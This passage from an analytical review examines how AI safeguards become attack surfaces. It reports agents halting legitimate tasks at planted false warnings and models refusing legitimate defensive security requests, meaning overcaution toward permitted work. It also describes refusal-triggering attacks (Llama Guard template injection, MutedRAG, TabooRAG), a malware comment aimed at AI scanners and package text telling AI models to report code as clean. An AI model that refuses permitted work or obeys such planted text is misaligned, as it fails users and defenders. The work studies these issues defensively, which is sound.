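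Some of the reported refusal rates also don't match the stated sample size. The main comparison supposedly included 61 harmless texts, so the smallest possible refusal rate above zero is 1.6%, but the table gives 0.6% and 0.2% for the two Llama 3.1 models. Those rates would fit 500 harmless texts, and an appendix describes tests of Meta SecAlign on 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. The Llama 3.1 rows therefore almost certainly come from this larger set, so Meta's smaller loss may partly reflect a fairer selection of attacks. The 54.5% for StruQ on Mistral fits neither size, since 33 of 61 is 54.1% and 34 of 61 is 55.7%.

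The figures for individual kinds of attack are also inconsistent. Attacks reportedly succeeded against the StruQ version of Llama 68%, 78% and 86% of the time in the three categories, so the overall success rate should be at least 68%, but the table implies 62.6%.

The Meta result is less dramatic but probably more informative. Refusals fell from 79.6% to 68.0% on 500 attacks (z ≈ 4.2), which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Meta's version is designed for applications that put untrusted text in a separate part of the prompt. When Li and Zhao put the attacks there, the model refused 79.6% of them, the same share as the undefended model, while refusals of harmless prompts rose to 3.6%.

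The label depends on where text came from, and an application usually knows whether it came from the user or from a web page. Li and Zhao therefore overstate the problem when they object that an application would have to know which text is hostile before it could label it correctly. Their objection has more force when users paste outside text into their own messages.

Li and Zhao report no matched control, so retraining in general could have caused the loss of refusals. The defended and undefended models may also have had different starting points. According to *May I have your Attention?*, training in the original StruQ design starts from a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. If the tested StruQ models followed that design, the undefended chat models had the advantage of earlier safety training that the defended ones never received.

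### Guardrails whose effect changes with the model

A defense outside the model avoids the problems of retraining, but its effect can still depend on the model it protects. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant. Five copies of one language model played the operators, and an attacker sent them up to ten messages per session. An attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost a critical safety function, such as heat removal, so no judge had to interpret text.

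One of the five roles was a safety adviser that reviewed the others' decisions. The researchers tested the team with and without the adviser, during normal plant operation and during a coolant leak, and with either no other guardrails or ten others. Each rate in the table comes from about 72 sessions.

| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini, no adviser | With adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5, no adviser | With adviser |
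|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal plant, no guardrails | 26.4% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Normal plant, ten guardrails | 20.8% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak, no guardrails | 23.6% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, ten guardrails | 29.2% | 29.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Average | 25.0% | 22.2% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

Lee and colleagues emphasize the second row, where the adviser almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT but seemed to help attackers against Claude. The evidence is strong for GPT's fall from 15 successes to one (z ≈ 3.7) but weak for Claude's rise from 24 to 31 (z ≈ 1.2), and attacks on Claude succeeded less often with the adviser in the other three conditions. The largest rise in the table, for GPT during the coolant leak without guardrails, has z ≈ 2.1, which is modest evidence because it is the most extreme rise among eight comparisons. On average, the adviser lowered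 the success rate by about three percentage points for both models, too little to distinguish from chance.

The adviser's benefit therefore varies a great deal, but the data do not establish that it harms one model and helps the other. Lee and colleagues caution that the sharpest contrast comes from one condition and one random seed. The attacker also wrote new messages for each model in this experiment, so chance variation in the attacks contributes to the differences.

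A possible explanation is that the Claude adviser's approval reassured operators who would otherwise have hesitated. In the session logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from attackers posing as people in authority, while the GPT adviser rejected the same kind of request. But the adviser always used the same model as the operators, so the experiment cannot show whether the adviser was poor or the whole team was easier to persuade. Giving the Claude operators a GPT adviser and the GPT operators a Claude adviser would test the explanation.

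The ten guardrails cut the average rate for GPT from 27.1% to 20.2%, but the rate for Claude went from 36.4% to 38.5%. The guardrails inspect formal action requests, and Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude may have expressed more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose. They call this "a plausible mechanism" and did not test it. Claude's rise of 2.1 points is small enough to be chance, so we may only need to explain why the guardrails didn't lower its rate.

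A similar reversal in *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is weaker still. The paper examines attacks that hide instructions in a tool's plain-language description, which an agent reads to learn how to use the tool. A guardrail based on Llama Guard lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4% but apparently raised it on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98.0% to 99.8%. With 160 runs per model, the rise amounts to about three runs. Gemini's rate was also already so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

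Liu and colleagues propose that the guardrail's own instructions interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse, but they did not test this. It is possible, because text that a guardrail adds to the prompt can change the model's decisions. Their other explanation is that the guardrail misclassified the planted instructions as normal requirements of the tool. That would explain the weak protection, but it doesn't imply that the guardrail made attacks easier.

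Guardrails can also help across a range of models. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check each tool call that an agent proposed. If Claude found a missing step, a wrong argument or an irrelevant call, it explained the problem and let the agent try again, up to twice. Scores rose by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points for all six models tested. A safety prompt alone changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

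Naik and colleagues compared the results of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 580 tasks with and without the guardrail. With the guardrail, the agent completed 30 of the 151 tasks it had otherwise failed, and failed two of the 429 it had otherwise completed. A paired test on those 32 changes gives z ≈ 4.9, so the improvement is much better supported than either of the apparent harms to Claude and Gemini.

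However, the scores measure whether an agent completed its task correctly, not how often an attacker succeeded. Only 182 of the 580 tasks were adversarial, and most of the methods the researchers used to make them adversarial, such as error messages and incomplete data, involved no attacker. A guardrail could therefore improve these scores while making prompt injection easier. Most of the researchers also work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the guardrail and judged the results, so the judging may have favored answers that the guardrail had shaped.

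## Attackers who trigger the safeguard on purpose

Some attackers trigger a safeguard on purpose to cause a refusal for someone else. The attacker puts content where the safeguard will read it, such as in a prompt template, a web page or a source file. The safeguard classifies the content as dangerous and refuses or stops. As a result, someone who had no part in creating the content doesn't get an answer, a finished task or a security check.

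The harm depends on what the safeguard does. A filter that screens requests can block a user. A model that answers questions from retrieved documents can refuse because of one planted document, so the accurate documents retrieved with it go unused. A model that reviews files for malware can refuse to keep reading, which may let a malicious file through. This last outcome is the most serious because it can enable a second attack.

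### Blocking a user

Zhang and colleagues' October 2024 study of Llama Guard was an early demonstration of this attack. It covered four kinds of access. In two, the attacker could insert text into the victim's prompt template, either knowing the safeguard's parameters or only being able to query it. In the other two, the attacker could poison the data used to train a model further, with or without a hidden trigger.

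When the attacker had the model's parameters, the inserted text made Llama Guard 3 block 82% to 99% of harmless requests, depending on the text's position and which words the researchers allowed. When the attacker could only query the model, it blocked 51% to 87%. Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 also caused Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of requests, but GPT-4o blocked under 1%. Poisoning the training with a trigger made GPT-3.5 refuse 78% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refuse 12.5%.

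Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to set off. Averaged over the seven test settings with known parameters, the share of blocked requests rose from 76% on the first version to 90% on the second and 93% on the third. Zhang and colleagues also tried two mitigations, randomly altering the input and adding protective text. Both reduced the attack's success, but the filters then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones when there was no attack.

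Someone who can edit a victim's template could disrupt the service even if there were no safeguard, for example by deleting the template. The filter mainly makes the attack harder to detect, because a few odd words are less noticeable than a broken program and the refusals look like the provider's own policy.

An attacker needs less access if victims submit the content that triggers the safeguard themselves. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and Yin (2026) altered harmless images so slightly that a person would not notice, and guard models then rejected legitimate requests that included them. The attack succeeded 84% of the time across four guard models. An attacker could publish such images and wait for people to use them.

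### Making retrieved documents unusable

Some AI systems answer questions using documents they retrieve, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This exposes them to attack by anyone who can add to the document collection, for example by editing a public web page. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document can make such a system refuse a particular question.

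*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that uses a model's safety training to make it refuse. The attacker plants text that matches a user's likely question but also contains an obviously harmful request. The model refuses the harmful request, so it never answers the question. The attack worked well on the models of the time, including GPT-4 on one of three question sets, but newer models mostly ignore the planted request.

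*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a subtler attack, TabooRAG. It plants a plausible document that makes the subject of an ordinary question appear to involve a legal or physical risk, but contains no instruction to refuse. The table compares the two attacks, using GPT-4 results from Suo and colleagues and GPT-5.2 results from Li, Wang and colleagues. The last column shows results after adding Prompt-Guard, a classifier that screens new documents for injected instructions.

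| Question set | MutedRAG, GPT-4 | MutedRAG, GPT-5.2 | TabooRAG, GPT-5.2 | TabooRAG, GPT-5.2, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.4% | 5.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |
| MS-MARCO | 24.6% | 2.0% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| HotpotQA | 79.3% | 4.6% | 94.5% | 76.0% |

Newer models' resistance to MutedRAG is therefore weak evidence that they resist triggered refusals in general. TabooRAG fails mainly when its document doesn't reach the search results. On Natural Questions, the document appeared in the top five results for 82% of questions, and GPT-5.2 refused to answer 76% of questions, so it refused nearly every time the document appeared there.

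The attacker does not need to query the target. Li, Wang and colleagues tuned their documents on a different model, and even those tuned on a small Llama 3 model made GPT-5.2 refuse 83% of the Natural Questions set. The researchers attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar things for similar reasons. The transfer fits this explanation, though models may also share other tendencies, such as treating official-looking text as reliable.

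None of the defenses tested worked consistently. Rewording the user's question reduced the attack's success rate on MS-MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but had almost no effect on the other two datasets. A second check of each refusal barely helped, probably because the planted document also gave the checker a plausible reason to refuse.

Both studies count an answer such as "I don't know" as a successful attack. A planted document can also cause that answer by pushing useful documents out of the search results, so some successes may have nothing to do with safety. Li, Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by adding all the documents that contained the correct answer, and the attack still mostly worked. Neither study compared the same model with and without safety training, so neither measured how much of the weakness comes from that training.

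Such refusals also occur without an attacker. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved documents can make models refuse harmless questions. The effect depended on how much harmful text there was and where it appeared, as well as on the subject and the model.

### Stopping an agent with a false warning

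The best evidence that a defense can itself cause this weakness comes from experiments on agents. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false compliance warnings in material that agents would read while doing legitimate office tasks, though the official records still showed that the tasks were allowed. Xiao counted the tasks an agent completed without the warning but failed with it, and compared the results under the agents' usual prompt and one that put caution first.

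On Gemini 3 Flash, the caution prompt raised that share from 9.8% to 86.3% of 51 tasks. The share rose from 21.6% to 64.7% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% on GPT-5.4. With no warning, Gemini completed 96% of the tasks under either prompt, so a test of ordinary performance would have missed the problem.

The caution prompt was extreme because it told the agent to stop at any sign of a restriction. An agent that halted at a false warning was following its instructions. The experiment therefore shows the damage done by that particular rule, and a milder safety prompt might do much less.

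Xiao also tested a prompt that told agents to check warnings from untrusted sources against official records or the content itself before stopping. On 15 document-analysis tasks with false warnings, Gemini completed 13% with the caution prompt and 100% with the checking prompt, while GPT-5.4 went from 33% to 73%. The gains were smaller on 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 went from 31% to 38%.

Checking a warning against records works only if the attacker cannot change those records. When Xiao forged only the label describing a warning's source, the agents mostly kept working, because the records still contradicted the warning. When Xiao changed the records too, the agents stopped in at least 93% of the document-analysis tasks, as they should have. The checking prompt must also keep agents cautious about real risks. In seven publishing tasks with confidential data, leaks fell from four to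 one on Gemini but rose from two to three on GPT-5.4. This is too little data to tell whether the prompt affects confidentiality.

### Silencing a malware scanner

WeLiveSecurity reported in September 2026 that the malicious script containing a fake nuclear-weapon request came from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The group used the script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The request was in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. The script's purpose was to install a program that downloads more malware.

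ESET reasonably infers that the comment was aimed at an AI scanner, since the comment has no other obvious use and the same group's malware has looked for conventional analysis tools. But the comment alone doesn't show that the trick worked. That would take evidence that the target used an AI scanner, that the scanner refused, and that the file then got through.

WeLiveSecurity also describes related cases in public software repositories. The security company Socket found that malicious packages on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, contained fake system instructions and text meant to trigger safety policies. Another company, StepSecurity, found instructions in the same campaign for any AI model to report the package as clean. In a separate case on npm, a repository for JavaScript, a malicious package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the limited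 amount of text a model can read at once.

Of the three attacks, only the policy-triggering text exploits a safeguard. Telling the model to report a clean result is ordinary prompt injection, and filling its reading limit could work on a model with no safety training. An evaluator who counted all three as exploiting a safeguard would overstate how much safety training adds to the model's vulnerability.

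### Over-refusal that an attacker could use

Defenders also get refusals that nobody planned. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system's configuration more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

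The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words common in attacks, such as "exploit", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests that stated the work was authorized, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed these statements but kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, which often include false claims of this kind.

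These rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, and in a sample of 200 responses this method counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. The requests with keywords also differed in other ways from those without them, so some of the gap between their refusal rates may reflect the tasks themselves. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both a keyword and a statement of authorization, appears to come from very few cases, since the published percentages fit five refusals out of ten.

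Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls the result a "safety-induced denial-of-service". But no attacker caused any of these refusals, so the data show only ordinary over-refusal. An attacker might exploit over-refusal in two ways that the study did not test. They could fill malware with words that make a defender's assistant refuse to analyze it, or they could choose techniques that the defender's model is known not to discuss.

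Campbell and Kale also argue that refusals will be worse for autonomous agents, which cannot rephrase a request as a person can. This is true only of agents that lack a fallback, since developers can program an agent to try another model or ask a person. But an agent that skips a refused step without reporting it would give its operator a false sense of security.

### Measuring the attacker's contribution

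A raw refusal rate mixes the attacker's effect with ordinary over-refusal. Evaluators can separate them by running the same legitimate requests with and without the attacker's content:

attacker-caused refusal rate = refusal rate with the content − refusal rate without it.

The ordinary rate has to come from realistic requests. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the ordinary rate in the image study by Shi and colleagues was 0.0–0.4% because they kept only images that the guard model already accepted and replaced prompts that caused false alarms. This filtering is a sensible way to isolate the attack, but it does not show how often the guard blocks real users in ordinary use. Suo and colleagues likewise removed questions that their system failed to answer without an attack, which made up 43% of HotpotQA and 13% of each of the other two datasets.

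To find how much of the attacker-caused rate a defense causes, evaluators must repeat both measurements without the defense and subtract again. Xiao's results allow this calculation. The table gives the net number of tasks, out of 51, that agents failed with the caution prompt but not with the usual one. The figures without a warning come from rounded percentages.

| Model | Extra failures, no warning | Extra failures, false warning | Difference |
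|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 26 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 17 | 8 |

For GPT-5.4, over half of the extra failures would have happened even without an attacker, because the caution prompt also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. For Gemini, all of the extra failures depended on the false warning.

Xiao's own measure, the share of tasks completed without the warning but failed with it, also counts tasks that an unreliable agent completes on one run and fails on the next by chance. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 88% chance of completing each task on every run, about 11% of tasks (0.88 × 0.12) would meet the definition even if the warning had no effect. Repeating the runs without a warning would show how often these chance failures actually occur.

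Evaluators also need to know how many people one attempt affects. In one MutedRAG test, 785 texts aimed at groups of similar questions appeared in the search results for 3,724 HotpotQA questions, or nearly five questions per text. On the other two question sets, the average was one or fewer. A TabooRAG document targets a single question but can affect everyone who asks it. When Zhou and colleagues used one agent to stall a shared guard model, other agents waited about two minutes, and the system completed 23% less work.

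Time to recovery should run from the first wrongful refusal until legitimate requests succeed again, including the time it takes someone to notice the problem. A planted document can keep triggering the safeguard until someone removes it from the collection. Zhou and colleagues point out that text in a shared code repository can affect later sessions and other developers. Detection may be slow because users are used to refusals and may not report them.

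### Stopping or continuing after a refusal

The harm from a triggered refusal also depends on what the surrounding system does next. The system can stop, which security engineers call failing closed, or continue without the check, which they call failing open. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on ten online shopping tasks by stalling the guard model until it reached a 30-second limit. This left the system without a verdict, so it had to either stop or continue, as it would if the guard model had refused to review.

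| Condition | Tasks completed | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, continue after timeout | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, stop after timeout | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completed tasks could easily be due to chance, so the individual actions are more informative. When the system continued, the agent submitted a payment that the guard model had not reviewed. The system blocked 34 of 55 actions when it stopped instead.

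If a system stops when a check is disabled, an attacker who can disable the check can't use that to get past it. The attacker can only cause delay, which is usually easier to reverse than a payment or a leak. But if the system stops at every refusal, anyone who can trigger a refusal can halt it, and delay can also be dangerous, for instance when an agent is containing a live intrusion.

A simple calculation makes the choice clearer. Let h be the probability that an unreviewed action is harmful, H the loss if it is, and B the loss from blocking a legitimate action. Continuing is better on average if

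h · H < (1 − h) · B.

If a fraudulent payment costs 200 times as much as a blocked purchase, continuing makes sense only when h is below about 0.5%. An attacker can trigger the refusal exactly when a harmful action is due, so an estimate of h based on past payments may fall below that threshold and still be far too low.

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker wins under either policy is too pessimistic, because their experiment applied a single rule to every action. A shopping agent could keep searching without review but stop before paying. A malware scanner could treat a refusal as an unfinished scan and hold the file, which would defeat the purpose of UAC-0099's comment. An attacker could still get harmless files held by adding similar text to them, but that would cause a delay rather than an infection.

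Operators can also send refused cases to a person, but WeLiveSecurity warns that attackers could cause delays by steering agents toward actions that need human approval. Operators can limit these delays by checking cases against trusted records first, as in Xiao's experiment, and by keeping a separate queue for each user so that one user's refusals cannot hold up everyone else.

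## Weaknesses in the safeguard's own code, supply chain and signals

An attacker who triggers a refusal is using a safeguard as designed, but safeguards also have the ordinary weaknesses of software. A guard model, a malware scanner or an AI gateway (a server that passes requests from an organization's applications to outside models) reads hostile input, holds permissions, stores data, depends on other people's code and returns signals.

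A safeguard has to read hostile input, so an attacker can always reach the code that reads it. A fault in that code could let a crafted message or file crash the safeguard or, in the worst case, run the attacker's code. An attacker who takes over a safeguard can also use its permissions, for example to approve an agent's actions or run up charges with a model provider. The safeguard's stored data is attractive to attackers because a log of flagged conversations may gather the most sensitive ones in one place. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists insiders who can read logs as a separate class of attacker. An attacker who corrupts a package that a safeguard depends on can reach everyone who installs that package. Outsiders can also learn something about the filter, or about the material it has inspected, from a refusal, a score or a delay.

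A collection of jailbreaks tests almost none of this. Software security has had a method for comparing such exposures since long before language models.

### Counting opportunities for attack

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its known bugs. They listed 20 kinds of opportunity in Microsoft Windows, such as open network sockets, running services and guest accounts. Each instance i of a type τ gets a weight ω, and the score is the sum of all the weights:

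attack surface = Σ_τ Σ_i ω(τᵢ).

A service adds 0.4 if it is only present, and 2.1 if it also starts by default and has administrator rights. One of the 20 types is an add-in that filters requests to a web server, much as a guard model filters requests to a chatbot. Each active filter adds 1.0, whatever its purpose.

Howard and colleagues then checked whether recommended security settings lowered the score. The settings reduced it from 598.3 to 395.4 on Windows NT 4.0 with a web server, and from 342.2 to 305.1 on Windows 2000. The Code Red worm, which spread through Microsoft's web server, did not affect systems with these settings. Many affected Windows 2000 users, including one of the three researchers, had not known they were running a web server. An inventory therefore has to list what is actually running, which may differ from what the operator remembers installing.

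The researchers advise against relying on the total. If one system has 50 open sockets and no weak accounts, and another has no open sockets and 50 weak accounts, equal weights would give them the same score, although they need different repairs. The researchers recommend comparing configurations of the same system, one type of exposure at a time. This method is well suited to comparing a chatbot before and after a defense is added.

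Manadhata and Wing later refined the measure. They start from entry points, where data comes into a system from outside, and exit points, where data leaves it. An attacker can use three kinds of resource through these points: methods (pieces of code), channels (connections) and stored data. Each resource counts in proportion to the damage an attacker could do with it and in inverse proportion to the effort of reaching it:

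attack surface = ⟨ Σ_methods d/e, Σ_channels d/e, Σ_data d/e ⟩,

where d is the damage potential and e the effort. Code with full administrator rights therefore counts for more than code with few rights, and a page open to anyone counts for more than one behind a login. The result is three numbers, which avoids adding connections to files.

### A chatbot before and after three safeguards

Suppose a company adds three safeguards to a customer-service chatbot: a vendor-hosted guard model, an audit log, and a queue where staff review messages the guard model has held. The damage and effort scores in the table are invented and run from 1 (low) to 4 (high).

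| What an attacker could use | Kind | When present | Damage | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat input | Method | Before and after | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Settings page | Method | Before and after | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Public web connection | Channel | Before and after | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Stored conversations | Data | Before and after | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Guard model's input | Method | After | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
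| Refusal message | Method | After | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Review page | Method | After | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Connection to the vendor | Channel | After | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Audit log | Data | After | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |

The safeguards raise the score for methods from 3.0 to 7.5, for channels from 1.0 to 1.5 and for data from 1.0 to 3.0. The review page scores high on damage because staff use accounts with more rights than a customer's to open text that an attacker wrote. The audit log is easier to reach than the stored conversations because more people in the company need to read it.

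The calculation so far leaves out the protection that the guard model provides. Howard and colleagues count security technology as one way to reduce an attack surface, and the damage-effort ratio can reflect this. If the guard model makes the chat input twice as hard to misuse, the effort for that row rises from 1 to 2 and the score for methods falls from 7.5 to 6.5. If the company also removes personal details from the audit log, the damage for that row might fall from 4 to 2, which would lower the score for data from 3.0 to 2.0. The inventory is most useful for decisions like these because it identifies additions that the company can shrink before anyone attacks them. It also gives evaluators a list of components to test.

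The scores measure exposure, not the number of exploitable flaws. The guard model's input scores 2.0 whether its code has ten serious bugs or none. Heumann, Keller and Tuerpe (2010) point out that a smaller attack surface makes a system less vulnerable only in a statistical sense, since code quality and other factors also matter. A rise from 3.0 to 7.5 is therefore a reason to look for flaws, but it does not show that any exist. Analysts should also state what they counted, because Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues report in *Attack Surface Definitions* that security professionals use the term "attack surface" in different senses.

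### Security products that weakened encrypted connections

There is good data on whether added exposure leads to real weaknesses in an older kind of safeguard. Antivirus programs and corporate network filters often inspect encrypted web traffic by ending the browser's encrypted connection, reading the content, and opening a second encrypted connection to the website. The browser accepts this because the product, or an administrator, has added a certificate to the user's device that makes the browser trust the product.

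In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) measured the effect on almost eight billion connections. Browsers differ in the encryption features they offer when they open a connection. If a request names one browser but offers features that browser never offers, other software has probably opened the connection. The researchers graded the inspecting software's features against those the browser would have offered, so each inspected connection had its own undefended baseline.

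| Where they measured | Connections inspected | Inspected connections that became less secure | Share of all connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 3.9% |
| Shopping websites | 6.2% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 54% | 5.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Between 10% and 40% of the inspected connections also offered encryption methods already known to be broken, so an attacker on the network could have decrypted the traffic. Inspection did improve security for some older browsers, but only modestly.

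The 97% figure may partly reflect software other than security products, because nearly half of the inspected Firefox traffic came from Android software that the researchers could not identify. The evidence is clearer for the shopping sites, where 58% of the inspected connections with identifiable software passed through antivirus programs and 35% through corporate filters, while malware accounted for only 1%.

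Tests of the products themselves gave similar results. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate filters exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws, such as failing to check properly whether a website was genuine. Of 20 antivirus and other programs for personal computers, 18 made connections less secure and half introduced severe flaws. Some manufacturers had written their own encryption code badly, and others had shipped encryption libraries that were years out of date. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* describes an earlier check, from 2015, in which the journalist Hanno Böck found that all three antivirus suites he examined lowered security.

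Most of this damage was avoidable. Avast's Windows antivirus offered websites the same encryption methods as the user's browser and got the top grade, while its Mac version offered an obsolete method and got the lowest. Bullguard went from the lowest grade to the highest between two versions. But with any product of this design, the browser can check only its connection to the product and has to rely on the product for the rest, as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains in its alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*.

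The researchers tested the products in early 2016, so the grades do not describe current versions. They also did not measure how much malware the products stopped, so the study cannot show whether users were worse off overall. It does show that many competent security companies introduced serious weaknesses at the same time, in products meant to protect users. An AI gateway also sits between two parties and reads everything that passes through it.

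### Leaks and outages from protective code

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway for sending requests to more than 100 models in one format, controlling spending, and running guardrails on the traffic. It has published unusually frank reports on its own failures. In March 2026, it reported that its guardrail logging could expose passwords and keys. If a customer's own guardrail returned the complete request as part of its result, the gateway logged that result, including the keys the sender had used to log in. Administrators could then see the keys in spending records, and anyone with access to the monitoring system could see them there.

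This is a defense-induced vulnerability in a strict sense, because without a guardrail there would be no guardrail result to log. It would not affect any attack success rate, since requests still worked normally and the guardrail's verdicts did not change. LiteLLM has fixed the fault but lists its duration as unknown.

Keys can be masked before they reach a log, but the masking code can itself cause failures. In August 2026, a change to LiteLLM passed its record of failed requests through an existing function that masks credentials. The function copied the record in a way that roughly doubled its size with every retry, making it about a thousand times larger after ten retries. At one customer in September, a single process reached 61 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system repeatedly shut down the gateway's processes. The failure required two other systems to be out of order at the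 same time, and no attacker was involved. An attacker who could cause both conditions might be able to cause the same outage, though LiteLLM reported no such attempt.

### When the security tool is the way in

In March 2026 attackers also reached LiteLLM's users through Trivy, a security scanner that developers run to find known vulnerabilities in their software. According to Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations*, attackers used a leaked access token to take over Trivy's release process, and LiteLLM's automated build system then installed the corrupted scanner. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice, quotes LiteLLM as saying it believes the compromise began in its security-scanning workflow. The attackers obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM and released two malicious versions that stole credentials. Datadog Security Labs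 found that the same campaign had already compromised Checkmarx, another maker of security tools.

PyPI is the main repository for Python packages. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over that period, so about 46% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. This is in line with PyPI's own estimate of 40–50%. Users who had fixed the version number in advance did not receive the malicious code. Neither did users of LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, because its developers had fixed the versions inside it.

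OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports a larger impact, on over 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines. Codekeeper gives the same numbers but adds that the security company CloudSEK calls them reconstructed exposure, which does not prove that attackers broke into any particular organization.

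In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, a Python library that checks the inputs and outputs of language models. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10 and states that researchers identified the package within about two hours. According to Gurucul's summary, the project's advisory traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub access token. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) states that the malware stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages. The advisory told users to return to version 0.10.0 and replace every credential on affected machines. Rapid7 lists 0.10.2 as a later safe version.

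The maintainers found no sign in their own logs that user data had left through their systems. This is weak evidence that no data was stolen, because malware of this kind normally sends stolen data to servers the attackers control.

The attackers had not singled out safeguards. According to LiteLLM's notice about the same campaign, it included malicious versions of over 170 JavaScript packages and a Python package from the AI company Mistral. This rough comparison suggests that much of the risk in adding a guardrail library is the risk of adding any library. A compromised safeguard can still do more harm than another library if operators let it read all traffic and give it valuable keys.

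### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after the March attack, and its *Security Update* (2026) announced isolated build environments and stronger security checks. On October 21, 2026, the new system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key for a LiteLLM gateway that somebody had put in a public code repository in May. Nobody had revoked the key (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026), and it led the attackers to three GitHub tokens. Arghire reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the attackers used stolen tokens to both submit and approve the malicious release.

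The Korean summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) describes LiteLLM's early account of the investigation, according to which the developers' tokens were in the logs of a LiteLLM gateway reachable from the internet. LiteLLM later warned that parts of that account were wrong or incomplete. If the part about the logs was right, they gave the attackers what they needed for their next step, much as the audit log could in the invented inventory.

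The October attack shows how a defense against one route can leave another open. After March, PyPI had recommended that projects publish directly from their official build system instead of using long-lived tokens, which lets users detect a release that came from elsewhere. It also recommended a human approval step. But the October release came from the official system, so it would have passed a check of its origin, and the attackers could supply the approval themselves. Its valid signature proved only where the software was built, not that the code was safe. LiteLLM has since stopped signing its container images with a stored key. This prevents the theft of that key, but by itself would not stop the official system from signing malicious code again.

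The gateway also made the theft more valuable because it keeps the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in one database. Whoever controls the server can use all those accounts. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware took these keys along with cloud credentials and saved browser passwords, and that it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. LiteLLM told affected users to delete the malicious files, reinstall version 1.106.2 and replace every secret that the machine could reach.

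PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore any package published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have stopped most automatic installations in all three supply-chain attacks, because PyPI blocked the March release after 152 minutes, researchers identified the May release within about two hours, and the October release was on PyPI for 104 minutes. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that finds such fixes and installs them without the wait. Detection might also slow down if everyone waited, since 13 of the reports about the March attack came from users.

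### What a safeguard's responses give away

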